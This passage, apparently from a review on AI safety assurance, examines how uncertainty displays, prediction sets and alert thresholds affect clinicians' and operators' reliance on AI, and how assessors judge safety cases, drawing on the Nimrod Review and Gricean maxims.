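Explaining an AI's certainty score may have little effect beyond that of the score itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, about 200 people in all, who made decisions with advice from an AI system. The groups received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Neither average confidence (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively) nor reported reliance on the AI differed significantly between them. The AI's certainty did have a small effect. In the group given uncertainty explanations, confidence averaged 5.87 when the AI was certain and 5.68 when it wasn't.

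Prediction sets have done better. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports a randomised trial in which people given sets completed their tasks more accurately. A larger set indicates more uncertainty and lists the alternatives. Set-valued advice also significantly improved accuracy in an experiment with 62 cardiologists reading electrocardiograms, although the researchers simulated the AI.

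How best to use a prediction set is less obvious. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares sets with calibrated probabilities and concludes that the optimal use of a set is "underdefined". Suppose that missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of a tumour is 20%, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 without a biopsy and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with one, so the clinician should order it. At 6%, the figures are 0.6 and 0.94, so the clinician should not. A patient at either probability could receive the set {cyst, tumour}, so the clinician can't tell from the set alone whether to order a biopsy. The clinician has to estimate the probability from experience, and that estimate may be wrong.

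A system can also withhold doubtful answers. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only some of them, for patients who could have several conditions at once. Hiding predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate AI did to diagnosis and treatment decisions, but it also changed how the clinicians balanced false positives against missed conditions. A clinician might take a blank next to "pneumonia" as mild reassurance. The maker should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, since overall accuracy could hide an increase in missed conditions.

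### Relying on AI too much and too little

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the danger of wrong advice most clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
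|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group lost almost half its accuracy. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, but they do suggest that a confident wrong answer could mislead even experienced radiologists. An uncertainty display would protect these radiologists only if it showed high uncertainty on the wrong suggestions. Showing low uncertainty on one of them could mislead the radiologists further.

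The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* relied too little on the AI. They adopted its advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where it was right and they were wrong. They also switched to its answer in 82 of the 569 cases where it was wrong and they were right, so the net gain was 57 correct answers in 1,953 disagreements.

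A maker can't assume that clinicians will follow an AI too readily, or that they will catch its errors. The optometrists at Moorfields gave the right diagnosis in only 28% of the cases where the AI's diagnosis was wrong. If that rate applied to an AI with a 5% error rate, the clinician's review would leave an error rate of 3.6%. That is a reduction by a factor of about 1.4, compared with the factor of ten between one safety integrity level and the next. The Moorfields cases were unusually hard, and clinicians might do better on ordinary ones, but a safety case that relies on human review needs a measurement of how often the intended users correct the AI's errors.

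The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Certainty signals were among the factors that influenced this match. Three of the 11 studies reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

### Too many alerts, misread numbers and too little time

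Even a good uncertainty estimator can produce mostly false alarms, because most outputs are correct. Suppose a clinic's model reads 1,000 scans a week and gets ten wrong. An estimator that flags nine of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs produces about 59 flags, of which about 50 are false. A stricter threshold might flag six errors and 1% of the correct outputs, for a total of about 16 flags.

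Clinicians may catch more errors under the stricter setting, even though the first setting flags more of them. If the first setting's many false alarms lead clinicians to check only 60% of flags carefully, they catch about 5.4 errors. If they check 95% of the flags under the stricter setting, they catch 5.7. These checking rates are invented, but they show why the maker has to test the threshold with the people who will receive the alerts.

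Operators can also misread a correct number. The 0.916 in the lung cancer example is a sum of weighted reconstruction errors, but a busy doctor could easily take it for a 92% chance that the prediction was wrong. Operators can misread the uncertainty wrapper's bounds in a different way. A small group of pictures can get a bound of 3.4% even if it contains no errors, and a driver or clinician who saw only "3.4%" couldn't tell that it reflected a shortage of data.

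These results come mostly from people at a screen and may not carry over to drivers or pilots. The optometrists took a median of about 90 seconds per case. In the Tempe crash, the car was about 110 metres from the pedestrian when its system first detected her. If the operator had needed two seconds to look up and react to an alert, the car would have travelled 39 metres in that time and then needed about 41 metres to stop, under the automatic system's braking limits. That leaves 30 metres, so the system would have had to alert the operator within about 1.5 seconds of detecting her.

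A later alert would have made the operator responsible for a collision she could no longer prevent by braking within those limits. When time is this short, the system should send its uncertainty to software that can slow the car early, and the maker shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard without evidence that people can respond in time.

### What assessors do with a safety case

Assessors have more time, but they may not agree on what the evidence means. In the nuclear exercise described earlier, three of the 12 experts still disagreed with the rest after a discussion. The eight clinical experts in the retinal study were unanimous on only 63.5% of cases, even with full access to the patients' information. These examples are a reason to record individual judgements before a panel settles on one verdict, though they don't establish how often assessors would disagree about an ML component.

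Agreement can be misleading too, if everyone starts from the same belief. The UK's Nimrod Review (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the review found that it had become a paperwork exercise, and that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying.

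This is a clear example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The review also found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Much of the uncertainty was therefore explicit in the documents, but the work was still accepted. Recorded defeaters help only if somebody must answer them before approval, so an ML maker could repeat this mistake by putting a poor calibration result in an appendix that nobody has to act on.

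Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, propose a way to judge how well people communicate about safety. They argue that a safety case can justify knowledge, but that this knowledge is fallible and later evidence may overturn it. To judge an exchange, they use four groups of maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice:

| Maxim | What it asks of the speaker | Possible application to a sign recogniser |
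|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | Report the lower bound on recall as well as the average |
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Don't claim calibration in fog without foggy test images |
| Relation | Be relevant | Give the assessor errors by weather, not the number of layers in the network |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Explain whether "3%" is a measured rate or an upper bound |

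How much explanation a result needs depends on the listener. Kaas and Habli use the example of an AI system that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. One developer can tell another that the system scored 0.94 on a standard accuracy measure without explaining further. A clinician may also need to know what the measure is and how it relates to the patient's safety.

Following the maxims would have exposed some of the Nimrod safety case's faults, since an orderly document would have put the open hazards where readers couldn't miss them. The maxims help less when a safety case makes a false claim that its writers sincerely believe. Kaas and Habli describe a good exchange as one that efficiently persuades the listener to accept a justified belief, and they assume that the belief is true. An assessor can't assume this, and a clear, brief and relevant safety case may make a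 false claim easier to accept.

In one imagined dialogue, a regulator asks why a ventilator system uses ethnicity, gender and age, and whether they will bias its predictions. The developer replies that analysis shows their importance to be near zero. This answer is relevant and brief, but it omits that nobody has trained a version without those inputs for comparison. The developer admits this only when the regulator asks a second question, so a regulator who didn't know what to ask might not have learned about the missing test.

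Picardi and Habli question whether regulators are ready to appraise ML evidence, and cite the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about an imbalance of skills between developers and independent assessors. An assessor who can't challenge a calibration report may be impressed by it without learning much from it, much as the optometrists trusted the AI more when they saw maps that made their diagnoses worse.

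Kaas and Habli's proposal is conceptual and has not been tested on assessors. The experiments on displayed uncertainty above didn't involve assessors either, so they can't show whether explicit ML uncertainty leads to better verdicts on safety cases. The kind of test suggested earlier for calculated confidence would also suit this question, with only half of the assessors seeing the uncertainty estimates. It should include sound safety cases as well as flawed ones, because estimates that only made assessors more cautious would lead them to catch more flaws without improving their judgement.
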